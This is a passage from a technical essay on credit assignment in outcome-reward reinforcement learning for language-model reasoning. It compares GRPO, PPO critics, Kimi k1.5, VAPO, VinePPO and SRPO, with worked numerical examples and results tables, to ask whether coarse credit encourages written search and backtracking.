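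The effect also depended on whether the model already tended to check its work. In ordinary multiplication, the number of checks was about the same whether or not the model learned from failures. In the version fine-tuned on checked solutions, the number grew only when the model learned from failures. This fits the argument about where the probability goes, since making an ending less likely won't produce a useful check if the model rarely checks anything.

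However, failures can't supply a direction of learning that successes lack, at least on average. For a given question, let *R* be the reward, *b* the baseline and *g* the parameter change that makes an attempt more likely. The average of *g* over all attempts is zero, as in the earlier derivation for single tokens, so the average contributions are

successes: (1 − *b*) E[*Rg*]

failures: −*b* E[(1 − *R*)*g*] = *b* E[*Rg*]

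On average, successes and failures push the model in the same direction. If the model solves a question 30% of the time and the baseline is 0.3, successes supply 70% of the average update and failures supply 30%. Ignoring the failures should make the average update for that question smaller without changing its direction.

The large difference between the two runs must therefore come from something this average leaves out. The most likely cause is noise, since Setlur and colleagues sampled only eight attempts per puzzle. Learning only from successes raises the probability of everything in a successful attempt and lowers that of equally good alternatives the model didn't happen to write. Over many updates, this could make the model's attempts less varied and leave it with fewer ways to continue after a mistake. Learning from failures counteracts this by lowering the probability of common choices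 that didn't work. Clipping could also matter, and so could the weights on different questions, since ignoring failures shrinks the updates from easy questions most.

Setlur and colleagues' theorem about failures fits this explanation because it concerns single samples. It considers a simplified setting where the model's most likely next action is wrong. There, a small enough update from one failed sample makes the model's choices more varied with a probability at least as high as that of sampling the wrong action. If the model learns only from successes, the probabilities of its choices stay the same unless it samples the right action.

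Setlur and colleagues also trained a very simple model that chooses among 100 actions and a stop action, remembering only its previous choice. Only one of the 100 actions earns a reward. At first the model usually stopped early and almost never chose the right action. With ordinary GRPO, its average attempt grew from 15 actions to 45, until it began to find the right action regularly. It then learned to choose that action directly, so it stopped searching and its attempts became short again. When training ignored failed attempts, neither length nor reward increased. The researchers didn't see language models move from searching to answering directly, probably because direct routes to the answers of hard problems are much more difficult to learn.

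### Room for a search to succeed

A reward at the end can't reinforce a search that is cut off before it reaches the answer. If the length limit is 4,000 tokens, an attempt that would have succeeded at 5,000 counts as a failure, and training discourages everything in it. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on easy mathematics problems with this limit, it did well within 4,000 tokens but gained nothing when they raised its limit at test time from 8,000 to 32,000. Training with a limit of 16,000 made learning harder because the attempts were so long, and the resulting model did worse when tested at 16,000 tokens than one trained with a limit of 8,000.

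Problem difficulty matters for the same reason. When training limited responses to 8,000 tokens, a model trained only on easy problems did better on the 2025 AIME, where it could use more tokens, than one trained on a mixture that included hard problems. Long searches on the hard problems usually hit the limit before they could earn a reward, so the model learned to give shorter answers.

Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 35.5% to 43.8%. Its pass@32, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose only from 65.2% to 67.2%, which is less than one extra problem. The researchers argue that training did more than make the model more reliable at what it could already do, but the pass@32 gain is too small to settle the dispute with Yue and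 colleagues.

### Learning not to retry

Rewarding only the last try can also teach a model to stop correcting itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question, told it that there might be an error without saying whether there was one, and asked for a second answer. When they rewarded only the second answer, both answers became more accurate, but the difference between them didn't grow. The model quickly learned to keep its first answer most of the time.

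Their explanation is that a model can do equally well on the training questions by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to get the answer right the first time and then repeat it. Only learning to correct mistakes will help on new questions where the first answer is wrong, but the reward doesn't distinguish between the two strategies.

The model's initial performance suggests an even simpler reason. On MATH problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right at first but only 41.4% after its corrections. It fixed wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and made right answers wrong on 15.8%. It would have scored 11.2 points higher by never changing an answer, so the reward favored keeping the first one. In the terms of *e3*, the model checked its answers too poorly for a second try to be worthwhile.

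Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, discourages the easy strategy. In the first stage, they reward the second answer while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to the original model's. The model can then improve its score only by improving the second answer. In the second stage, they reward both answers and add a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with a matching penalty for turning a right answer into a wrong one.

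| Training on MATH | First answer | Second answer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

Most of SCoRe's improvement over the original model came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. This happened on 1.4% of the problems, down from 15.8%, while the share of problems where it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. It also had fewer wrong first answers to fix.

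These results are compatible with R1-Zero's because the two setups differ. Kumar and colleagues forced a second try after a complete answer, whether or not the model had any reason to doubt the first. A model writing one chain of thought can retry when it notices a problem and otherwise continue. But their experiment shows that rewarding only the last of several tries isn't enough to make a model explore in the early tries or correct its mistakes in the later ones.

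### When training finds the direct route

Training may lead a model to a more direct method even when it can earn full reward by wandering and backtracking. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The input lists the links of two separate chains of *n* points each, in any order, followed by a starting point on one of the chains. The model writes points one at a time until it reaches the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting point, and 0 otherwise.

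Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this task without writing intermediate steps. With written steps, a single layer is enough, and at least two kinds of solution earn almost full reward, so the outcome reward barely distinguishes between them. One follows the links forward to the end. The other usually steps backward and occasionally forward, which makes for a very long walk, but it reaches the right end because it almost never leaves the chain.

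The theorems describe which solution training finds, and they depend on how many training examples are easy, meaning that they start near the end of a chain. In Theorem 2, a fixed share *c* of the examples start within a constant distance of the end. After training time of order

*n*² / (*cε*²)

every step goes forward with probability at least 1 − *ε*, for any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. So the model learns the direct route, not the backtracking one, and applies it to longer problems.

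Theorem 3 covers the case where every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. Training then barely changes the model's behaviour for a time that grows exponentially with *n*. To see why, suppose the untrained model has a 5% chance at each step of making a jump that causes it to lose its place. It has an 86% chance of avoiding this for three steps, but only a 0.6% chance over 100. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. On long problems, the final reward therefore gives almost no information about whether any particular step was a good one.

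The theorem assumes that training follows the exact average gradient, so noise isn't the cause of this failure. Exact step-level credit has the same average gradient, so it wouldn't help either. The model first needs problems on which its choices noticeably affect its chance of success.

Both theorems rely on strong assumptions:

- The model has one layer and uses linear attention, a simplified way for a transformer to combine information from its input.
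- It can write only points, not links, and can't write the same point twice in a row.
- Before training, it already prefers stepping forward to stepping backward, but it also has some chance of switching chains.
- Training changes only the attention weights, which begin by treating all points alike. The other weights are fixed at values that encode the two ends of each link.
- Training is continuous and uses exact gradients.

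Theorem 2 also requires the training examples to be either very easy or fairly hard, with none in between, although Ran-Milo and colleagues think this requirement comes from how they wrote the proof. The main results still held in experiments that relaxed most of these assumptions.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following the required format. On test problems of difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy after training only on problems of that difficulty, 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture that stopped at 10. Including easy problems helped a lot, but the paper overstates the difference when it describes training on hard problems alone as failing entirely, since that model still solved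 more than half of them. In a simpler version where each variable depended on only one other, 98 of 100 correct solutions used the same efficient procedure, tracing the dependencies back from the target and then calculating the values in order.

The chain task has a reliable rule for the next step, since the link to follow is always in the input. A backward step never reveals anything useful, and a longer walk has more chances to switch to the wrong chain. Countdown has no such simple rule, so a model may have to try a move to find out whether it works. The theorems show that outcome rewards don't favor backtracking when it doesn't help, but they have little bearing on problems where a model has to search.

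### Whether reflection is ever the best strategy

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, ask whether ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model any reason to reflect once training is complete. They prove that a model can reach the maximum training reward without ever reflecting. A model that has memorized the right answer to every training question gains nothing from trying a wrong approach first. They demonstrated this by training a model with GRPO and a limit of 32 tokens per response. The model learned to skip the reasoning and give only the answer. Its training accuracy eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did much worse on new questions.

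This shows that reflection isn't necessary for the best possible training score, but training proceeds through improvements that are available to the current model. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time and can recognize its mistakes can improve by retrying more often, even if a perfect solver would never need to. Setlur and colleagues define a useful check as one that raises the current model's reward on a task that some optimal model could solve without the check.

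Zhang and colleagues think uncertainty about new questions is the better reason to reflect. Their theory uses Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps several hypotheses about its task, updates their probabilities as it learns more, and chooses actions partly for the information they provide. In their example, four candidate answers are equally likely. A model that can test each candidate and rule it out will always find the right one, while a model that can't respond to what it learns has at best a one-in-four chance. With more levels of choices, that chance shrinks exponentially, but the model that tests candidates still succeeds if it has enough time.

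The second model's advantage depends on a reliable signal after each candidate. Language models usually don't get one while reasoning, so they must rely on their own checks, and the benefit depends on how good those checks are.

The training method BARL samples several answers to a question and treats each as a hypothesis about the right answer. It then gives more credit to steps that look useful under hypotheses that the reasoning so far hasn't ruled out. In a toy task, a model had to write a given symbol three times in a row and could keep trying until it succeeded or ran out of space. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorized the two sequences that worked in training and failed when the symbol was new. A model trained with BARL learned to try a new sequence after each failure, so it could find the sequence for the new symbol.

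The gains on real mathematics problems were much smaller. Averaged over four benchmarks, BARL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy to 60.3%, compared with 58.4% for GRPO, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's to 59.3%, compared with 58.9%. BARL also reached the same accuracy with fewer tokens, up to 50% fewer than GRPO on the smaller model. The untrained version of that model reflected more often than the BARL version but got far fewer answers right. It also used more than ten times as many tokens in some comparisons, which gave it more chances to write reflective phrases.

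## Did coarse credit push the search into the text?

The idea that coarse credit explains textual search can mean three things. It might only mean that a model can learn to search in its text when every token of an attempt gets the same credit. It might mean that uniform credit encourages search more than step-by-step credit would. Or it might mean that coarse credit is why models search in their text rather than in their activations.

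R1-Zero shows that coarse credit permits textual search, since DeepSeek trained it with GRPO. It is harder to say whether coarse credit also encourages search. The best-known argument that it does comes from the Kimi Team.

### The Kimi Team's argument

*Kimi k1.5* gives an example in which a model has written part of a chain of thought and could continue with either a step that leads directly to the right answer or one that contains errors. The paper first argues that an oracle value function, which gives the model's exact chance of success at any point, would rate the direct step higher. This is true by definition if the errors lower that chance. The paper is also correct that standard credit assignment would then give the flawed step a negative advantage, and training would make that step less likely.

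The team then argues that the flawed step is still valuable because the model can learn trial and error from it. This is partly right, since a model can't practise recovering from mistakes it never makes, but only the skill of recovering is worth keeping.

A reward for the final answer reinforces the flawed step when the model recovers from it and counts against the step when the model doesn't. The last part of the argument covers only attempts in which the model recovers.

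### Putting numbers on it

Suppose the model takes the direct step half the time and the flawed step the other half. The direct step leads to a right answer 90% of the time. After the flawed step, the model backtracks 20% of the time, and when it does, it succeeds 80% of the time. If it doesn't backtrack, it always fails.

The value after the flawed step is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the value at the start is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.53. An exact critic therefore gives the flawed step an advantage of 0.16 − 0.53 = −0.37.

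With whole-trajectory credit and a baseline of 0.53, the flawed step gets +0.47 if the attempt succeeds and −0.53 if it fails. Only 16% of the attempts that contain it succeed, so on average it gets

0.16 × 0.47 − 0.84 × 0.53 = −0.37

The same calculation for the other steps gives:

| Step | Exact credit | Whole-trajectory credit, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct step | +0.37 | +0.37 |
| Flawed step | −0.37 | −0.37 |
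| Backtracking after the flawed step | +0.64 | +0.27 |
| Carrying on after the flawed step | −0.16 | −0.53 |

The last two rows differ between the columns, but backtracking beats carrying on by 0.80 in both, as the earlier derivation predicts. Only that difference affects the average update, so coarse credit discourages the mistake and encourages the recovery exactly as much as an oracle would.

Under both kinds of credit, the penalty on the mistake also shrinks as the model gets better at recovering. If the model backtracked every time, the value would be 0.85 at the start and 0.80 after the flawed step, so the flawed step would have an advantage of only −0.05.

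The chain task that Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed fits this, since training on final answers alone led to the direct route, not the backtracking one.

### A trial is not the same as a mistake

One might object that the example is unfair to the Kimi Team, because much of what a searching model writes is a reasonable guess that turns out to be wrong, rather than a mistake in any useful sense. Would exact credit discourage those guesses?

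Suppose a question has four candidate answers that look equally likely to the model. It has space to test three of them, and its tests are perfectly reliable, so its chance of success is 3/4. If the first candidate it tries is wrong, it has two tests left for three candidates, so its chance falls to 2/3 and an oracle gives the guess an advantage of −0.08. If the first candidate is right, the advantage is +0.25. The first guess is wrong three times out of four, so the advantages average to zero over many such questions.

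So an oracle would penalize an unlucky guess on one question, but training on many questions would discourage only the kinds of guess that do worse on average than the alternatives. Whole-trajectory credit would do the same.

*Kimi k1.5* also gives a broader reason for wanting exploration: the team cares about good strategies for new problems, not just accuracy on the training problems. The goal is sensible, but coarse credit doesn't serve it any better than exact credit does, since both train the model to increase its average training reward. To reward recovering from mistakes beyond the correct answers it leads to, developers would have to change the reward itself, as Kumar and colleagues did by adding a bonus for corrections.

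### What survives of the argument

Real training uses samples, and the two kinds of credit differ there. An exact critic gives the flawed step −0.37 every time, while whole-trajectory credit reinforces the step in 16% of the attempts that contain it. If the same flawed step appeared in eight attempts, the chance that their weights added up to a positive number would be only about 0.4%. But a language model can make so many different mistakes that a particular one may appear only once in a group, and then the update has a 16% chance of reinforcing it.

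This noise also affects backtracking. One in five backtracks in the example ends in failure, and whole-trajectory credit then discourages the backtrack. On average, only 1.6 attempts in a group of 16 would contain any backtracking, and about 19% of groups would contain none. Backtracking might therefore persist in one training run after a few lucky recoveries and disappear in another, but there's no obvious reason this noise would favor search.

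Bias in the update could also matter, because clipping and reusing old attempts both break the equality between coarse and exact credit. Kimi k1.5's update uses attempts sampled from an earlier version of the model. It gives each whole response its reward minus the group's mean, and adds a penalty on the squared change in the response's log probability. The formula does not treat recoveries specially, so any effect on search would have to be indirect.

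The Kimi Team's worry makes most sense if the critic is imperfect. Suppose a critic has learned that text with an error in it usually ends in failure, but hasn't learned that backtracking changes this. It might estimate the value at 0.05 both before and after the model backtracks. Backtracking would then get no credit at λ = 0, where the advantage is just the change in the critic's estimate. Whole-trajectory credit would still favor backtracking by 0.80, because it doesn't use the critic's estimates. A critic could also make the opposite error, associating the word "wait" with success and rewarding it wherever it appeared.

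### A critic that made models stop reasoning

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that damaged long reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with PPO on competition mathematics, after fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples with the thinking in tags. Following common practice, they started the critic from a trained reward model. Accuracy on AIME problems ended at 5.6%, and responses became much shorter.

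A reward model learns to score finished responses, so this one gave low scores to text that was obviously unfinished. As a critic, it estimated lower values early in the response than later. Each early token seemed to raise the expected reward simply by bringing the response closer to completion, and so got too much credit. The researchers attribute the shortening to this bias, since the score from the program that checked the answers did not depend on length.

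To fix PPO, they trained the critic on the model's responses before starting to update the model, which stopped the collapse in length. They also used λ = 1 for the critic's training targets, so that the final reward reached the early tokens at full strength, while keeping λ below 1 for the model's own updates. With responses limited to 8,000 tokens, the repaired PPO reached 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the scores were 48.8% and 38.9%.

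They also varied how finely the repaired critic divided the credit:

| λ for the model's updates | Accuracy on AIME |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

At λ = 0.95, a token's credit depends mostly on the critic's value estimates over the next few dozen tokens. If the model makes a mistake and recovers from it 1,000 tokens later, the recovery adds practically nothing to the credit for the mistake. The Kimi Team expected this to hurt the learning of long reasoning, but accuracy was about 12 points higher than at λ = 1. The experiment measured accuracy and length but not backtracking, so the model may have made fewer mistakes and also recovered from fewer. The experiment does show that fine-grained credit can train a model to reason well at length when the critic is decent, and that a bad critic can destroy that ability.

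### Open-Reasoner-Zero

In the best-known open PPO run, the critic mostly didn't make credit finer. People often cite models trained with PPO as evidence that textual search doesn't depend on coarse credit, but a model is only good evidence for this if its critic did make credit finer.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes using PPO, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer, no reward for format and no KL penalty. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base with GRPO, and needed about a tenth as many training steps.

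They set both λ and the discount to 1. (The discount makes a reward worth less the later it comes, and at 1 it has no effect.) As explained earlier, the critic then supplies only a baseline, and never compares the position before a step with the position after it. For an attempt that takes the flawed step from the example, backtracks and succeeds, the different schemes give:

| Step in the recovered attempt | Same credit for every token | Critic with λ = 1 | Critic with λ = 0 |
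| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed step | +0.47 | +0.47 | −0.37 |
| Backtracking | +0.47 | +0.84 | +0.64 |
| Finishing correctly | +0.47 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

These figures assume an exact critic. At λ = 1, the credit varies from token to token, and an accurate critic makes it less noisy. But the flawed step gets the same positive credit as it does without a critic. Open-Reasoner-Zero is therefore weak evidence on whether penalizing mistakes suppresses search.

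Hu and colleagues think their critic improved credit assignment, and they give some evidence from repetitive text. The critic assigned lower values to responses that had started repeating themselves, and tokens after the start of the repetition got more negative advantages than GRPO would have given them. However, the lower values can't explain the more negative advantages. At λ = 1 the advantage is the reward minus the value, so a lower value makes the advantage higher. With an accurate critic, the advantages of tokens that follow repetitive text would average about zero, because the values would already reflect the likely failure. The more negative advantages may come from normalizing advantages across each batch, or from a critic that still assigned repetitive text too high a value.

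Their evidence on reflection is also weaker than it looks. They counted a response as reflective if it contained "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" or "however". Correct reflective responses were longer than the average response throughout training, and both lengths grew. This comparison has the same weakness as DeepSeek's word count, because longer responses are more likely to contain such words anyway. It shows that correct responses contained these words, but not how much more common the words became.

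Hu and colleagues tried finer credit by setting λ to 0.95, and the reward rose much more slowly while response length collapsed. This seems to support the Kimi Team and contradict Yuan and colleagues, who got better results at 0.95 than at 1. The results probably differ because the critics were trained differently. Hu and colleagues initialized the critic's output layer randomly and don't describe training the critic in advance or giving it a separate λ. If λ = 0.95 also applied to the critic's training targets, the final reward would have had little effect on the targets for early tokens, and the critic would have been learning largely from its own predictions.

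### VAPO

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the credit finer in a way that does bear on the question. Their system builds on the repaired version of PPO, but sets λ for the model's updates according to the number of tokens in the response, *l*:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 *l*)

For a response of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998. At that value, a change in the critic's estimate 500 tokens later gets 37% of its full weight, and a change 5,000 tokens later gets almost none.

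Suppose that in the recovered attempt from the example, the critic is exact, and the model goes back 1,000 tokens after the mistake and finishes 2,000 tokens after it. The mistake then gets −0.37 + 0.135 × 0.64 + 0.018 × 0.20, or about −0.28. If the model goes back after 50 tokens and finishes after 100, the mistake gets about +0.37. So VAPO penalizes a mistake that takes a long time to correct, even when the attempt succeeds, but can reward one the model catches quickly.

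VAPO produced longer responses than DAPO, which assigns credit coarsely by giving every token of an attempt the same advantage. If penalizing recovered mistakes were bad for long reasoning, VAPO's responses should have been shorter. VAPO also scored higher on AIME 2024, 60 against 50. Both systems started from Qwen2.5-32B, without first training on examples of reasoning.

The comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because VAPO differs from ordinary PPO in seven ways and the critic is only one of its differences from DAPO. VAPO also includes a term that makes every token of a correct attempt more likely, including any mistakes, which is another form of coarse credit. Without that term, the score was 54, still above DAPO's. With λ fixed at 0.95 instead, it was 45, so credit can be too fine, at least with a critic of that quality. Without training the critic in advance, it was 11.

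*VAPO* reports response length but not how often the model checked its work or backtracked. Other experiments have shown that a longer response needn't contain more search. The model's next-token choices were also less varied than DAPO's late in training, which could mean that it explored less. The run does show that a sensible critic doesn't have to shorten the reasoning text. Ordinary PPO, with the badly initialized critic, scored 5 in the same comparison, and that model ended up answering questions without reasoning first.

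### TinyZero

The claim that the algorithm hardly matters goes back to *TinyZero*, a small reproduction of R1-Zero's training on Countdown and multiplication that costs less than $30 to run. Its developers report that a 3-billion-parameter base model learned to search and verify its own work. In their announcement thread, they added that long reasoning emerged with PPO, GRPO and PRIME. PRIME rewards individual tokens, using a reward model trained on final-answer correctness.

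The PRIME run is the most informative here, because PPO makes the credit finer only if λ is below 1. If a model learned to search while getting token-level rewards, then coarse credit isn't necessary for learning to search. But the developers hadn't tuned the three algorithms carefully and declined to draw quantitative conclusions about which was better, so we don't know whether the model searched as much with PRIME as with GRPO. Some base models also search a little on Countdown before any training on it, and answers are easy to check, so almost any working algorithm would probably make them search more.

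Together, TinyZero, VAPO and the repaired PPO make it unlikely that models reason at length in text only because of coarse credit. The evidence on whether coarse credit produces *more* search is much weaker, because none of these projects changed only the credit and counted how often the model abandoned one approach for another.

### Why write the search down at all?

There are good reasons for a model to search in its text whatever kind of credit it gets. The most basic is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out one after another before it writes a token. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there.

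In Theorem 1, Ran-Milo and colleagues make this precise for models that must answer their chain task in a single step. For any fixed number of layers, there is a chain length and a set of starting points on which every such model falls short of full reward by at least a fixed amount.

The proof starts from Li and colleagues' result that a transformer of fixed depth with no chain of thought can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, the functions that fixed-depth circuits can compute with a reasonable number of simple counting gates. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a TC⁰ solution to the chain task would also give a TC⁰ solution to a known harder problem, working out the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects. That would contradict the widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. A fixed number of written steps doesn't help either, so the text has to get longer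 as the problem does.

The theorem is about what a network can compute, so it applies equally to models trained with GRPO, with an exact critic or by imitation. But it doesn't fully explain textual *search*. It concerns problems of growing length, and a large network can solve short ones internally, as GPT-4o did when it traced paths of up to five steps. It also shows only that the model needs written steps, and the direct route along the chain consists of written steps without any search.

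Search needs many steps in a row when each attempt depends on the result of the last, as when a model has to find out why one approach failed before it can choose the next. If the candidates are independent, a wide enough network could in principle test them side by side. Countdown with four numbers has 1,152 paths, but each is only three moves long, so the depth limit alone doesn't force a model to write that search out. The practical difficulty may be that current networks haven't learned to test so many candidates at once.

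Coarse credit doesn't directly favor text over activations either. The update for a token changes weights throughout the network that produced it. If comparing two plans internally leads to a better token, a reward for the final answer can strengthen that comparison, just as it can strengthen a written one.

The Kimi Team also wanted the search in the text for practical reasons. A conventional planning program keeps a tree of partial solutions, gets a critic's feedback on each, and uses this history to decide which to extend. *Kimi k1.5* points out that the partial solutions and the feedback can both be language, so the tree can be flattened into one long text and a model can learn to do the planning itself. The number of tokens then replaces the program's computing budget, and the model can be used without complicated parallel machinery. The team trained with a context window of 128,000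 tokens and found that performance kept improving as they allowed longer contexts.

The training text matters as well. Base models already wrote corrections and second attempts before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a form of written search that was already there. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages used to train R1-Zero's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it hadn't included them deliberately. Text doesn't record what went on in the writer's head, so it provides no comparable supply of examples for internal search.

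Finally, R1-Zero was not penalized for writing at length. It could use tens of thousands of tokens, and an undiscounted outcome reward is the same whether the right answer comes after 500 tokens or 50,000. Hu and colleagues warn that a discount factor below 1 leads models to end their responses too early. With a factor of 0.999 per token, a right answer after 5,000 tokens would be worth less than 1% of an immediate one, and searching would almost never improve accuracy enough to offset the discount.

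The Kimi Team used a milder length penalty after seeing responses grow much longer during training. For each question, they adjusted the reward by between +0.5 for the shortest attempt and −0.5 for the longest, multiplied by a weight. Wrong answers could lose reward for being long but not gain it for being short. Among three right answers of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, the adjustments before weighting are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. An attempt that contains a mistake and its correction will often be the longest. The team left the penalty out at the start of training because it could slow learning, then applied it for the rest of the run. The penalty discourages long searches, but every token in an attempt still gets the same credit.

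## What happens to the search when credit is made finer?

If coarse credit encourages models to search, finer credit should make them search less, even when the reward still depends only on the final answer. Zhang's survey lists 56 methods for making credit finer in language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026, 21 of them for reasoning. Some have the model finish a partial solution several times to see how often it succeeds from there. Others, known as self-distillation, have a copy of the model reread an attempt alongside a correct solution or other feedback. Most of the evidence on search comes from self-distillation, but this evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because the copy has information that the model doesn't.

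### Estimating value from sampled continuations

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) kept PPO but replaced its critic with sampling. A language model can restart from any point in a solution, because all it needs is the text so far. At the start of each reasoning step, the current model finished the solution nine times, and the share of correct answers was used as the value at that point. Every token in a step then got the change in value over that step as its advantage. The model didn't train on the continuations.

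In the earlier puzzle (make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4), the step "30 + 4 = 34" lowered the value from 0.50 to 0.20. With nine continuations at each point, the estimated advantage would average −0.30, with a standard deviation of about 0.21, compared with a standard deviation of 0.40 for whole-trajectory credit. VinePPO would therefore usually penalize this step even in an attempt that later recovered, and the Kimi Team wanted to avoid such penalties.

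Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two mathematics models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and on grade-school word problems. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods they compared, and its lead was larger on MATH. It matched PPO's best result with 9 times fewer updates on the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer on the larger one. Each update took longer, but VinePPO still reached that result in about a third of PPO's time on the smaller model and two-thirds on the larger.

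They also checked PPO's critic against values estimated from 256 continuations. For most of the run, the critic rated the best of five possible next steps highest only about as often as chance, even though its estimates explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the rewards, a standard measure of how well a critic is trained. Its errors also grew later in the solution, while those of the sampled estimates shrank. This would be a serious weakness in a long search, where a model may repair a mistake thousands of tokens after making it.

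VinePPO's results are less informative about search itself. Before reinforcement learning, both models were fine-tuned on the two training sets, whose worked solutions mostly go straight to the answer, so the models probably did little backtracking that finer credit could have suppressed.

### What the continuations cost

*VinePPO*'s comparison with GRPO gave each method the same number of attempts per question but didn't count the continuations. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* does count them, in a set of 1,668 training runs on six small models. Its main method cuts each attempt at five points, samples four continuations from each cut, and adds each segment's change in estimated value to the usual GRPO advantage. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, the result depended on what the two methods had in equal amounts:

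| Held equal | Accuracy compared with ordinary GRPO (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Number of updates | +1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |

Most of the reversal arises because the finer method generates much more text per update. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average half as long as the attempt, so 20 continuations add as much text as ten attempts. They therefore make up 10/11, or 91%, of everything the model writes, which matches the reported share. For the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the finer method made 50.

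Sampling one continuation per cut reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time. The study also tested a variant modelled on VinePPO that made four updates from each batch. With the same training time as GRPO, it scored 1.1 points lower. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured their time savings against PPO, which has to train a critic, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

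The compute needed for sampling wasn't the only problem. The same study tried a critic that predicted value from the model's activations, which took very little compute and needed no continuations. With the same number of tokens, one version finished 0.4 points below GRPO and another finished 0.7 above. Both were slightly behind GRPO once the time spent fitting the critic was counted.

These runs provide little evidence about long search. The Qwen2.5-1.5B attempts in the table were limited to 380 tokens, and attempts in the other experiments to at most 768. Sampling also takes more compute relative to an attempt's length as attempts get longer, because there are more places to sample from and each continuation is longer. With nine continuations every 100 tokens, a 500-token attempt would need continuations totaling about 22 times its own length, and a 10,000-token attempt about 450 times.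 But whole-trajectory credit is also noisier in long attempts, so finer credit would have more room to improve on it.

### Going back to the mistake

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps make no difference, so sampling from every step is wasteful. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) resample only from the point where an attempt went wrong. Their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), prompts the model to write its reasoning as a series of thoughts. When an attempt fails, the same model rereads it and identifies the first incorrect thought. The training program cuts the attempt just before that thought and samples four new continuations. It compares their rewards as GRPO does but trains only on the new text, so the credit goes to what the model did differently from that point on. The program also samples four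 ordinary attempts at each question.

Samanta and colleagues prove that targeted resets can help greatly in an idealized setting with a perfect error finder. If only a tenth of the positions offer a clearly better next action, their guarantee requires 100 times fewer samples for targeted resets than for random ones.

SRPO's results were mixed. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct were trained on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. But on new olympiad problems, Qwen scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. On physics questions, it scored 26.6% before training, 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% after SRPO. Such a large gain in physics, without a gain on the kind of problem the model practised, may come from something other than better reasoning, such as a change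 in how it gives its answers.

The results are clearer in programming, where SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster, while resetting to random points did no better than GRPO. So the benefit came from finding the error, even though the model wasn't very good at it. Claude Opus 4.5, as judge, placed about half of the resets at or before the real error. For those resets, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the reset came too late.

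SRPO does search, but the training program does the backtracking, not the model. After an accurate reset, the text the model learns from contains neither the mistake nor the return to an earlier point. Samanta and colleagues note that the trained model still writes direct solutions. Late resets may accidentally teach some recovery, because they leave the error in the text and the model has to correct it or work around it.

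Going back doesn't help much when the model has no better idea of what to do next. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, collected 334 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They gave the model one of its failed attempts together with a reference solution, and asked it to find the first error and write a single replacement step. They then had it continue from different points, 32 times per problem:

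| Where the model continues from | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The beginning | 0.10% | 40 |
| Just before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.07% | 29 |
| A replacement step written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| A replacement step written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

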